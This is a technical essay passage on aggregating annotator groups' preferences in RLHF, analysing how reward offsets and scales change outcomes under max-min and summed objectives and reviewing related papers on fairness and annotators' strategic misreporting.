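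Some compromises between the sum and the minimum are also sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Blackorby and Bossert describe the Kolm–Pollak rules, which rank options by −Σ_k exp(−γ r_k). These rules approach the sum as γ goes to zero and the minimum as γ grows. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling γ, so a developer who chooses γ, like one who chooses β, is choosing it for rewards of a particular scale.

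### One minimum for all prompts, or one for each

The max-min objective, in the form that Zhong and colleagues also use, takes the minimum after averaging over prompts. One could instead take it on each prompt and average afterwards:

averaged: min_k E_x[R_k(x)]
prompt by prompt: E_x[min_k R_k(x)],

where R_k(x) is group k's expected reward on prompt x under the policy.

The averaged minimum depends on the offsets only through each group's average, E_x[c_k(x)]. If B's rewards are 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the other half, the errors cancel in the averaged minimum but not in the prompt-by-prompt minimum. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, both with the rewards of the example, and the policy picks one response for each. The prompt-by-prompt minimum selects b both times. If B's rewards are raised by 5 on one prompt and lowered by 5 on the other, the prompt-by-prompt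 minimum selects a on the first and c on the second. The averaged minimum selects b on one prompt and c on the other, both before and after the change.

So the averaged version needs only one comparison of levels between the groups, rather than one for every prompt. Unlike the prompt-by-prompt version, it also lets a group's gains on some prompts make up for its losses on others. But the average offset depends on the mix of prompts. In the two-prompt case, if the prompt where B's rewards are 5 too high makes up 60% of the training set, B's average is 1 too high. Adding prompts on one topic can therefore change which group counts as worst off, even if no annotator's preferences change and the policy responds to every prompt as before.

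### Are comparisons between people facts or value judgments?

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, because each of us can observe only our own. On this view, someone who adds up utilities may have good moral reasons for doing so but isn't reporting a finding. Roberts writes that Robbins's claim that such comparisons are meaningless still casts a shadow over welfare economics. Robbins was right if the only evidence is pairwise choices, since they determine neither a group's offset nor what its scale measures.

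But choices aren't the only possible evidence. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) blames the view that they are on an unreflective and harmful application of 1920s philosophy of science to questions of welfare. Roberts quotes Sen's example that Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, a comparison few people would hesitate to make. Roberts adds that we can easily grasp what it means for one person to be better off than another, but much less easily what it means for one to be three times as well off.

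John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism in the 1950s, thought that people compare their satisfaction with someone else's by imagining themselves in that person's position, with that person's tastes, upbringing and circumstances. If general psychological laws connect these things with satisfaction, a comparison is a hypothesis about the world, though a hard one to test. A member of A could then estimate how bad response a is for the members of B, but two people who try this may disagree. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studies how to merge conflicting sets of comparisons into one. If the comparisons contain information only about levels and differences of utility, the only methods that meet a mild set of conditions adopt one person's comparisons and discard the rest, so averaging violates at least one of those conditions.

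Harsanyi also proved a theorem that seems to support the sum without any comparison. Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, states a version of it. Suppose that each person and the planner rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then the planner's utility must have the form

v(x) = Σ_i a_i u_i(x) + b.

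If the planner also prefers any lottery that someone prefers and nobody opposes, the weights a_i can all be positive.

As Peitler and Schlag observe, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling a person's utility and halving their weight leaves v unchanged, so choosing the weights requires the comparison that seemed unnecessary. In the example, with a weight of 1 on A, the best single response is a if B's weight is 1, b if it is 4, and c if it is 7, so the theorem excludes only d.

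It does exclude the minimum, though. Responses a and c both have a minimum of 0, so a planner who considers only the minimum is indifferent between them. A coin flip between a and c gives A an expected 2 and B an expected 0.5, so its minimum is 0.5. The planner therefore prefers the coin flip to either response, which no expected-utility maximizer could do. A defender of the max-min objective can answer that the flip is fairer because it gives both groups a chance at their favourite, and that a theory of collective choice should allow for this. According to Hosoya, Sen considered the exclusion of the maximin principle a very serious problem.

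Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people choose between gambles and shouldn't be read as the strength of their preferences. Hosoya proves that when the theorem and a similar one for strength of preference both apply, the two kinds of utility must coincide. He finds this surprising enough to conclude that one of Harsanyi's axioms is stronger than it looks. Bradley–Terry rewards are fitted to annotators' comparisons of single responses, and not even to choices between gambles, so a group's expected reward need not predict how its members would rank policies that mix responses.

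Even if the comparison between groups isn't a measurement, one can still defend a normalization as a decision about fairness. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects reasons why computer scientists normalize utilities. One is to give everyone an equal say: when each voter has one unit of utility to spread over the options, nobody gains influence by using larger numbers. Without such a limit, the sum favours the people whose utilities are scaled up most, and the minimum favours those whose utilities are scaled down most.

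Aziz also offers a justification that doesn't compare people's utilities. Suppose an outcome achieves a fraction α of the largest possible sum of normalized utilities. Then no other achievable outcome, with everyone's utility from it multiplied by α, would make someone better off than the first outcome and nobody worse off. For positive utilities, this remains true in any units.

Equal say is a reasonable aim where groups differ in taste, but it is harder to defend when one group has much more at stake, as the sick child does in Pearce's example. If the planner considers only x and y and gives each child one unit of utility to gain or lose, the four who want an extra toy outweigh the one who would die. Anyone who objects to that result is comparing what the children stand to lose, and thinks the comparison is at least roughly true.

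A decision may need only a rough comparison. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen, 1970) examines cases between full comparability and none. As Roberts explains Sen's approach, the planner keeps every set of units that the evidence allows and ranks one option above another only if every set gives that ranking. Suppose evidence established that one unit of B's reward is worth between 3 and 5 units of A's. Response b has the largest sum throughout that interval, so a developer wouldn't need the exact figure. If the evidence allowed anything from 1 to 5, b would still beat c and d, but a and b would remain unranked against each other. Roberts also describes putting probabilities on the possible units and ranking options by the expected sum. This always produces a complete ranking, but one based partly on conjecture.

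## Max-min training on unnormalized rewards

Taking the minimum across groups is meaningful only if the levels of their rewards are comparable, and pairwise choices do not determine those levels. MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, takes the minimum over unnormalized rewards, so its result depends on each reward model's arbitrary zero point.

### The algorithm, step by step

The first stage is the clustering procedure from the background section, a form of expectation-maximization, which is a general method for data in which a relevant label (here an annotator's group) is missing. In each round, annotator h joins the group u for which

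Π σ(r_u(x, y⁺) − r_u(x, y⁻))

is largest, where the product runs over h's comparisons, y⁺ is the response h chose and y⁻ the one h rejected.

The product contains only reward differences, so a reward model's offset doesn't affect which group an annotator joins, but its scale does. Suppose eight of an annotator's ten choices agree with group A's reward model. A's model has a gap of 5 on each pair, and B's has a gap of 0.5 in the opposite direction. A's model assigns such a low probability to the other two choices that B's model fits the annotator better, even though it favours the rejected response in eight of the ten pairs. An occasionally careless member of A can therefore end up in B, where the extra disagreement shrinks B's rewards further.

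The second stage trains the policy. It starts from an initial policy π₀ and repeats three steps:

1. Estimate each group's expected reward under the current policy, F_u(π_t) = E[r_u(x, y)].
2. Select the group with the lowest value, u_min = argmin_u F_u(π_t).
3. Make one update that raises F_u(π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) for the selected group, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

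The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect the selection. The zeros matter in the second step because it compares the average of one reward model's scores with the average of another's. No rescaling before this comparison appears in the pseudocode or the appendices. Many implementations of PPO standardize a quantity derived from the rewards before each update, but by then the algorithm has already selected a group.

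### How an offset moves the weights

If one group's rewards are lower than every other group's for every response, that group has the lowest expected reward under any policy. Training therefore selects it at every step and produces the same policy as ordinary RLHF on that group's reward model alone, so the other groups have no influence. This is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, except that nobody chose the group in advance. A developer who logged the selected group would see the same one at every step, but couldn't tell from the log whether that group really was worse off with every response.

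Smaller offsets have a partial effect, which is easiest to see in the dual form of the objective. The minimum of several numbers equals their lowest possible weighted average, so

min_k R_k(π) = min_λ Σ_k λ_k R_k(π),

where R_k(π) is group k's expected reward and the weights λ_k are nonnegative and sum to 1. Max-min training looks for the policy that does best against the least favourable weights. Because the penalized objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, one can also find the weights first. For fixed weights, the best policy has the exponential form given earlier, and substituting it into the objective leaves

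D(λ) = E_x[β log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_k λ_k r_k(x, y)/β)].

The max-min weights minimize D. If each group k's rewards rise by c_k(x), D(λ) rises by Σ_k λ_k E[c_k(x)]. This extra term penalizes weight on groups whose rewards rose more, so the minimizing weights shift toward the other groups.

The algorithm contains no weights. But once two groups have nearly the same expected reward, training alternates between them, and each group's share of the updates roughly matches its λ, as long as the updates are similar in size.

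In the example, adding 5 to B's rewards changes the best single response from b to a and makes A the worst-off group instead of B. The table also gives the results for other constants and A's weight in each case. B gets the remaining weight.

| Constant added to B's rewards | Best single response | Best mixture, no KL penalty | λ for A, no KL penalty | λ for A, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | c | c only | 0 | 0 |
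| 0 | b | 2/7 b, 5/7 c | 1/7 | 0.004 |
| 2 | b | 6/7 b, 1/7 c | 1/7 | 0.29 |
| 3.5 | a | 2/3 a, 1/3 b | 1/3 | 0.95 |
| 5 | a | a only | 1 | 1 |

Every response except d is the best single choice for some value of the constant. With the KL penalty, raising B's rewards by 3.5 increases A's influence from almost none to almost all. That shift is close to the difference of 3 between A's rewards for b and c, so an offset doesn't have to be large relative to the rewards to reverse which group training favors.

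### What the first experiments tested

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried max-min training on GPT-2, a small language model, which they trained to write film reviews. In 80% of the preference data, the favoured review was the one a sentiment classifier rated more positive, and in the other 20% it was the shorter one. RLHF with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

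These two groups hardly conflict, because the minority was indifferent to sentiment and the majority was indifferent to length. A short, enthusiastic review satisfies both, and a wide range of weights would produce one. The experiment shows that giving a group its own reward model can preserve its preferences, but it barely tests the selection of the worst-off group. The labels also contained no noise, since either the classifier or the length determined every label. As with any unanimous choices, no finite reward scale fits such data best.

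The larger experiment used groups with opposing preferences. It used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the annotators. In the first dataset, P1, one group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In P2, one group preferred concise answers and the other very informative ones. In P3, one preferred friendly answers and the other unfriendly ones. The single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance on P1.

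Chakraborty and colleagues evaluated each trained policy on 50 instructions. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers, from each group's point of view, with those of the untrained Tulu2-7B. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won.

| Training | P1, simple | P1, expert | P2, concise | P2, informative | P3, friendly | P3, unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
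| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Max-min training gains 10 to 15 points for each minority over the single reward model trained at 10:1. But the simulated annotators behind the max-min reward models were evenly divided between the groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, and the gains over it range from 0.8 to 8 points. Each figure is based on about 50 comparisons, which gives a standard error of around 7 points, so no single gain is convincing, although all six have the same sign.

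These win rates could have revealed a bad offset only if it was extreme. A win rate measures how often a group prefers one answer to another, and adding a constant to that group's rewards doesn't change its preferences. In the example, each group prefers b to a random response from the reference policy 62.5% of the time (counting a tie as half a win), whether B's rewards are the original ones or 5 higher. A win rate well below 50% does show that a group is neglected, as in the 10:1 row, but two win rates above 50% are compatible with many different weights, and so with many different offsets.

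The P1 figures also suggest that part of the gain does not come from the weights. With max-min training, the two groups' win rates add up to 117.5. If the groups' preferences were strictly opposed, the win rates would add up to 100, because every win for one group would be a loss for the other. So GPT-4 must have rewarded something that both groups want, perhaps the general quality of the answers, which training on either group's rewards might have improved.

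Researchers could test this directly by adding a constant to one group's rewards, training again and comparing the two policies. An easier check would be to report how many updates each group received. Chakraborty and colleagues did neither. The accidental offsets in their experiments may have been small, because reward models that start from the same pretrained weights start at the same reward level, and the training loss does not push that level up or down overall. But then max-min training would treat the groups as equally well off because of how their reward models were initialized, which is unrelated to how satisfied either group is.

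### When the worst-off group is also small

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities. As the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, the max-min policy served it less well, and the two groups came close to parity only at about 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this to estimation error. A separate reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Selecting a small group at every step doesn't help that group much if its reward model misrepresents the group's preferences.

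Their remedy is to let the groups share part of the reward model:

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_u.

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features, usually taken from the last internal layer of a frozen language model, and B is a matrix that turns these features into K shared traits. The vector w_u contains group u's weights on the traits, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. Because everyone's comparisons contribute to B, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, not just the group's share. For a group with 1% of the data, this makes the bound ten times smaller.

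They compared this method with plain max-min training on two tasks, using formulas with values between 0 and 1 as the groups' true scores. In the film-review task, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. On new data, a 1% minority's average score was 0.590 under plain max-min training and 0.687 with shared traits. For a 20% minority, the scores were 0.673 and 0.725. Max-min training on the true scores reached 0.808.

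The other task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Both groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the remaining 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to a Socratic style, which uses guiding questions.

| Minority's share | Minority score, plain max-min | Minority score, shared traits | Majority score, plain max-min | Majority score, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
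| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 0.687 | 0.609 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.538 | 0.530 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |

Shared traits helped the minority when it was smallest, but at 15% and 20% the minority did better under plain max-min training. Sample size alone doesn't easily explain the plain method's results, because the minority scored higher with 1% of the data than with 5%. At 5% the majority scored 0.687 and the minority 0.137, as one would expect if training had mostly selected the majority. The irregularity could come from offsets that differ between training runs, a minority reward model that was wrong about the Socratic style, or ordinary variation between runs. The final scores can't distinguish these explanations, but each group's share of the updates might.

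The conference version, *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026), acknowledges that preference comparisons identify each group's reward "only up to a group-specific additive constant". It argues that the linear form of the rewards restricts them enough to make comparisons between groups well defined. The formula has no constant term that could vary freely by group, but the zero of the rewards then depends on the arbitrary zero of the features, as in the model of Zhong and colleagues.

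More data doesn't solve this. The error bound of Mukherjee and colleagues weights mistakes mainly by their effect on differences between compared responses. A feature that encodes only the prompt is the same for both responses, so adding comparisons doesn't tighten the bound on a group's weight for that feature. The sharing also doesn't tie the groups' levels together in these experiments, because with two groups and at least two traits, B can hold a separate column for each group. The film-review experiment used two traits and the mathematics experiment used sixteen.

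Mukherjee and colleagues state, as a theoretical result, that the worst-off group under the max-min policy is always the one whose own ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over the responses. Group u's ideal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_u(x, y)/β). The result can't be true in general, because changing a group's offset can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy. In the example at β = 1, the ideal policies have entropies of 0.65 for A and 1.30 for B. Adding 5 to B's rewards makes A worst off under every policy but leaves both entropies unchanged.

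The error is in the proof, which Mukherjee and colleagues give in the extended version. The proof drops the term log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r_u(x, y)/β), which differs between groups and contains each group's offset. Their estimate of how many comparisons are needed to identify the worst-off group relies on this result. A rule that did select groups by entropy would not need the groups' rewards to share a common zero, but it would favour groups with small reward gaps, which can come from noise or from disagreement among a group's members.

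In a third experiment, on dialogues with an assistant, the comparison between groups depends on where the reward models put zero. The majority's reward put 70% weight on harmlessness and 30% on helpfulness, while the minority's counted only helpfulness. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the minority does not have the lower reward, because its average scores are positive and the majority's are negative. Three of the minority's four averages are in fact slightly negative, though all four are above the majority's. The scores came from two pretrained reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If those models learned from comparisons, as reward models usually do, their zeros are arbitrary. Adding 0.5 to every harmlessness score would raise the majority's averages by 0.35 and put them above the minority's in all four cases.

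### Taking the worst case over losses

Offsets cancel if one compares how badly the policy predicts each group's choices instead of how much reward each group receives. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this without fitting reward models at all. Their method works with a loss that is defined directly on the policy. A common one comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without an intermediate reward model:

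ℓ = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. A response scores higher the more training has raised its probability relative to the reference policy.

The algorithm keeps a weight α_g for each group. At every step it draws a group at random, with equal probability regardless of size, and then draws one of that group's comparisons. It multiplies α_g by exp(η ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that comparison and η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. It then changes the policy to reduce ℓ, with an update proportional to α_g. Groups whose choices the policy predicts badly therefore gain weight, much as groups with low rewards do in max-min training.

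Since the loss contains only the difference in reward between two responses, nobody has to choose a zero point for the rewards. But the method treats groups with equal losses as equally well served, and a group's loss also depends on how predictable its choices are. If a group's annotators often disagree with each other or contradict themselves, even a policy that fits them perfectly has a high loss.

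Groups A and B show how much this can matter. Suppose annotators compare all six pairs of responses equally often. The lowest average loss any policy can reach is 0.15 for A and 0.65 for B, while a policy that treated every pair as a coin flip would have a loss of 0.69 for both. Minimizing the larger of the two losses gives each group a loss of 0.66. B's loss is then within 0.01 of its minimum, while A misses most of the possible reduction from the coin-flip loss. About 86% of the weight is on B, and the policy makes c the most likely response, followed by b, a and d.

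B has so much weight because its annotators' choices are hard to predict, whatever the reason. If the choices were hard to predict because the annotators were in a hurry, B would still gain weight. A developer could correct for this by subtracting the lowest achievable loss for each group from that group's loss. That would require training a separate policy for each group first, and the remaining differences would still depend on how noisy each group's choices are.

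## How scale decides which group dominates a summed reward

When developers add up group rewards, the scales of those rewards affect the trained policy, but their offsets don't. The exact formula for the best policy shows how large the effect of scale is.

### The policy that maximizes a sum

Write R(y) = Σ_k w_k r_k(y) for the weighted sum of the groups' rewards. For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

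Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Now define a candidate policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into the objective leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy.

The groups' separate contributions are easiest to see in the log-odds of two responses:

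log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (1/β) Σ_k w_k (r_k(y₁) − r_k(y₂)).

Each group shifts the log-odds by its reward gap times w_k/β. The weight and the reward appear only as a product, so the scale of a group's reward acts as a second weight.

### Population share, declared weight and effective weight

Three quantities are easy to confuse. A group's population share is the fraction of people who belong to it. Its declared weight is the w_k that the developer writes into the objective. Its effective weight is the declared weight times the scale of its rewards, with that scale measured in a unit that means the same for every group.

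When one reward model is trained on all groups' data, each group's population share already acts as a weight. *PAFO* (2026), which trains reward models for user groups of unequal size, treats a model fitted to all the data as the majority's model and fine-tunes a copy of it on each minority's data. Once the groups have separate reward models, population share makes larger groups' rewards more accurate, but otherwise affects the sum only if the developer uses it as the weight w_k.

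In the background section's example of a hundred annotators, the group of twenty has a declared weight of 0.2, yet it contributes 0.92 to the summed reward gap, while the group of eighty contributes 0.50 in the other direction. Whether the small group's effective weight is too high depends on how noisy each group's choices are. If choice noise is equal in both groups, the small group's members care 7.4 times as much about this pair, and its effective weight is 0.2, as declared. If they care no more than the others but choose with 7.4 times less noise, its effective weight is about 1.5, compared with 0.8 for the majority. Both explanations fit the same data, so nobody can calculate an effective weight from comparisons alone.

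### Two thresholds in the example

Suppose we multiply group B's rewards by s and leave A's as they are. With equal declared weights, the sums are 4 for a, 3 + 0.5s for b, s for c and −5 + 0.1s for d. Response a has the largest sum when s is below 2, b when s is between 2 and 6, and c when s is above 6, while d never has the largest sum.

With a KL penalty, the policy moves gradually from one response to the next. The table gives the best policy at β = 1, with each group's expected reward in its original units. The probability of response d stays below 0.1% throughout.

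| s | a | b | c | Expected reward, A | Expected reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 37% | 3% | 3.51 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 3.28 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.66 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 0.57 | 0.90 |

Going from s = 1 to s = 9 lowers A's reward by 2.95 and raises B's by 0.69. This is a net loss if a unit of each reward is worth the same, but a net gain if one unit of B's reward is worth nine of A's, because B's gain is then 6.2 in A's units.

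Any rule for setting the groups' units sets a value of s, and leaving the rewards alone sets s = 1. Reasonable-sounding rules can put s on different sides of a threshold. One rule is that both groups must gain equally when their favourite response replaces a random one from the reference policy. Before scaling, A gains 3.5 and B gains 0.6, so s is 5.8 and b wins. Another rule is that both groups must have the same distance between their best and worst responses. Before scaling, that distance is 9 for A and 1 for B, so s is 9 and c wins.

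### Normalizing also changes the force of the KL penalty

Either multiplying B's rewards by 4 or dividing A's by 4 sets s to 4. Dividing A's rewards gives sums a quarter as large, so at the same β the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference. The table separates this effect from the change in balance between the groups.

| Rewards | β | a | b | c | d | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
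| As fitted | 1 | 60% | 37% | 3% | <0.1% | 0.61 |
| A's divided by 4 | 1 | 29% | 38% | 29% | 3% | 0.18 |
| A's divided by 4 | 0.25 | 21% | 58% | 21% | <0.1% | 0.41 |
| A's divided by 4 | 0.15 | 14% | 73% | 14% | <0.1% | 0.61 |

At β = 1, dividing A's rewards by 4 makes the policy choose d more often, even though both groups rank d below b and c. This happens because the penalty is now larger relative to the rewards, so the first two rows don't show that normalization itself makes the model worse for everybody. Dividing β by 4 as well gives the same policy as multiplying B's rewards by 4 at β = 1, and that policy almost never chooses d.

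A developer can isolate the change in balance by tuning β after normalizing until the new policy is as far from the reference as the old one. In the example this takes β = 0.15, and comparing the first row with the last shows that b replaces a as the main response. The developer can isolate the effect of the penalty by keeping the normalized rewards and varying only β, as in the last three rows. Nobody can solve for the right β in advance for a real language model, so the practical method is to train at several values, measure each policy's KL divergence from the reference, and compare normalizations at equal divergence.

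### A measured case of one reward dominating another

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured this kind of dominance while training language models on mathematics problems without an answer key. They used two signals from the model itself. Agreement is the fraction of the model's sampled answers that match a given answer, so it lies between 0 and 1. Self-certainty is higher when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words, and it has a different numerical scale.

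The two signals, self-certainty and agreement, had equal declared weights. When Joarder and colleagues added them first and standardized the sum afterwards, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement throughout training. A signal's gradient is the direction and size of the change it contributes at each update. Standardizing the sum divides both signals by the same number, so it corrects the sum's overall size but not the balance between the signals. When they standardized each signal separately before adding, the two gradients were similar in size. After 280 training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 67.2% of the GSM8K problems with separate standardization and 46.5% without it.

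These signals weren't the preferences of annotator groups, and the gain in accuracy doesn't carry over to such groups. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, so one can check which balance of signals works better, but there is no such check when A and B want different responses. The factor of 10 to 20 doesn't carry over either, because it depends on how the two signals are defined.

The gradient from a reward is proportional to the reward's standard deviation over the policy's current responses. Under the uniform reference policy, this standard deviation is 3.5 for A and 0.39 for B, so A's gradient on the response probabilities starts out about nine times as large as B's. But much of A's spread comes from d. Once training has nearly eliminated c and d, the policy chooses between a and b. A's rewards for these two differ by 1 and B's by 0.5, so A's gradient is only twice as large. A large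 ratio early in training may therefore reflect a strong dislike of a response that neither group would choose.

No one seems to have published this kind of measurement for reward models of annotator groups, although it would take little more than logging each group's reward on the responses sampled during training. The nearest evidence confirms only that reward models differ in scale. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared how existing reward models score different demographic groups, and had to normalize the differences between groups for that reason.

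### Should a group with larger rewards count for more?

The argument for leaving the scales unchanged is that a sum is supposed to reflect how much people care. If c would serve A badly while B barely notices the difference between its options, giving both groups the same spread of rewards removes the difference the sum was meant to capture. Someone who wants the groups to have equal influence regardless of what is at stake could use a vote instead.

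Normalizing can also amplify noise. Suppose a group is indifferent between two responses and its annotators compare them 500 times. The fitted reward gap will typically be about 0.09 in either direction, by chance. A rule that scales every group's gap to 1 multiplies this chance gap by 11 and lets it offset another group's real preference.

These arguments hold only if the scale tracks how much people care. But the scale also reflects noise and disagreement within the group, so leaving scales alone can give a group more weight merely because its annotators were careful. Developers who keep the fitted scales assume that noise is equal across groups, while those who equalize them assume that stakes are equal or decide that stakes should not matter. Which assumption is better depends on how developers recruited the annotators and what the prompts are about.

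### Exaggeration

If larger rewards bring more influence, annotators who know this have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Aziz gives an extreme case from dividing goods, where a rule that maximizes the sum of reported values gives everything to whoever reports the highest value for every item. Annotators who compare responses can't report a number, but they can make a weak preference look strong by choosing the same way every time.

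In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method strategyproof if honest labeling is every labeler's best choice, whatever the others do. They prove that neither max-min training nor a summed objective from Zhong and colleagues has this property. In their example for the sum, labeler 1 values response p at 0.5 and q at 0.75, while labeler 2 values p at 0.5 and q at 0. With honest labels, p wins by 1 to 0.75. If labeler 1 answers as though p were worth 0, p's total falls to 0.5 and q wins. To do this under the Bradley–Terry formula, labeler 1 only has to pick q over p 68% of the time instead of 56%.

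Capping rewards doesn't solve the problem. In a simplified version of their worst case, ten labelers each prefer p by a gap of 1, and an eleventh very slightly prefers q. Each of the ten picks p 73% of the time. The eleventh picks q every time, so the gap fitted to that labeler's choices grows until it reaches the cap. If the cap is above 10, the eleventh labeler outweighs the other ten in the sum.

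Giving every labeler the same range would stop this, since p would then win by ten to one, but it wouldn't stop selective exaggeration. Suppose a normalization fixes the range of B's rewards at 5, so that s = 5 and b wins with 5.5 against 5 for c. If B's annotators label as though b were no better than a, B's rewards become 0, 0, 5 and 0.5. The range is still 5, but c now wins with 5 against 4 for a and 3 for b. B's annotators get their favourite, c, by picking it over b 73% of the time instead of 62%, and by choosing a and b equally often when comparing the two.

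Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, prove a general result of this kind for groups whose rewards are nonnegative and have either a fixed maximum or a fixed sum. A group that gives its least favourite response a positive reward, and isn't indifferent between all responses, can always gain by understating that reward. If the lowest reward is already zero, the group can usually gain by misreporting in another way.

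Sun and colleagues also tested two kinds of misreport with Llama-2 7B, an open language model, using a harmlessness reward model and a humour reward model to represent two groups. A group could overstate its size or subtract part of the other group's reward from its own, and both raised its expected reward. Overstating its size by some factor has the same effect as multiplying its rewards by that factor, but a developer can check a headcount. To reduce computation, they chose the final model from a fixed set of blends instead of training a new one for each report.

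One remedy is to charge each group for the loss its report causes the others, so that each group does best by reporting honestly under a summed objective. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or a company through its labelers' pay. Sun and colleagues note that their payment rule doesn't extend to max-min training, because that objective isn't a sum.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without payments, a strategyproof method with k labelers can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total reward. They propose taking the median of the labelers' weights on each feature instead of the average. Someone already above the median can't move it by exaggerating, so under further assumptions the gain from lying shrinks as the data grow. The same limit applies to a labeler who sincerely cares ten times as much as the others.

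Kleine Buening and colleagues offer theory and Sun and colleagues simulate the misreports, so this work doesn't show that annotators exaggerate in practice. A contractor who is paid by the item and doesn't know how the developer will combine the labels has little reason to exaggerate, and in a group of a thousand, one person's labels barely change the group's reward model. The risk is greater when an organization recruits annotators to represent its side and can tell them how to choose, and their labels would look exactly like those of people who care a great deal.

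## Setting the zero: anchoring rewards to a worst response, a reference model or a group's best

Max-min training needs a zero for each group's rewards. Comparisons don't supply one, so developers have to choose it, and the usual way is to pick a benchmark, or anchor, and subtract the group's reward for it:

r̃_k(x, y) = r_k(x, y) − z_k(x),

where z_k(x) is group k's reward for the anchor on prompt x. Any arbitrary offset in r_k is also in z_k, so it cancels, and the result no longer depends on how the reward model was initialized. It depends instead on an assumption, namely that groups are equally well off when each receives its anchor.

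*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this choice for rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour, which have the same free offset. It fixes the offset by requiring the average reward under an anchor policy μ to equal a chosen number g(x). The anchor can be a fixed action, an outside option or an average over all actions. With several groups, g could differ between them, and setting g to 1 for A and 0 for B would mean that A is one unit better off than B under the anchor. The methods below compare groups by setting g to 0 for all of them.

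In the example, which group is worst off depends only on the difference z_A − z_B. The best single response is c if this difference is below −0.5, b if it is between −0.5 and 3, and a if it is above 3.

### The worst response

One option is to set each group's zero at its least favourite response:

r̃_k(x, y) = r_k(x, y) − min_y′ r_k(x, y′).

One way to fix the arbitrary offset in each group's rewards is to set the reward of the group's worst response to zero. This treats every group as equally badly off with its own worst response. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) consider this option in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* but prefer a different anchor.

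A's rewards for a, b, c and d become 9, 8, 5 and 0, while B's stay at 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.1. Response c now has the largest minimum, with B worse off at 1 and A at 5. A counts as well off with a, b and c because it dislikes d so much. If d would be a disaster for A, and B merely finds response a slightly dull, both outcomes still get a reward of 0, and A loses priority even though it has the worse outcome to fear.

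The choice also depends on which responses are on the list, including d, which was never a serious candidate. Without d, A's worst response is c, A's rewards become 4, 3 and 0, and b wins instead of c.

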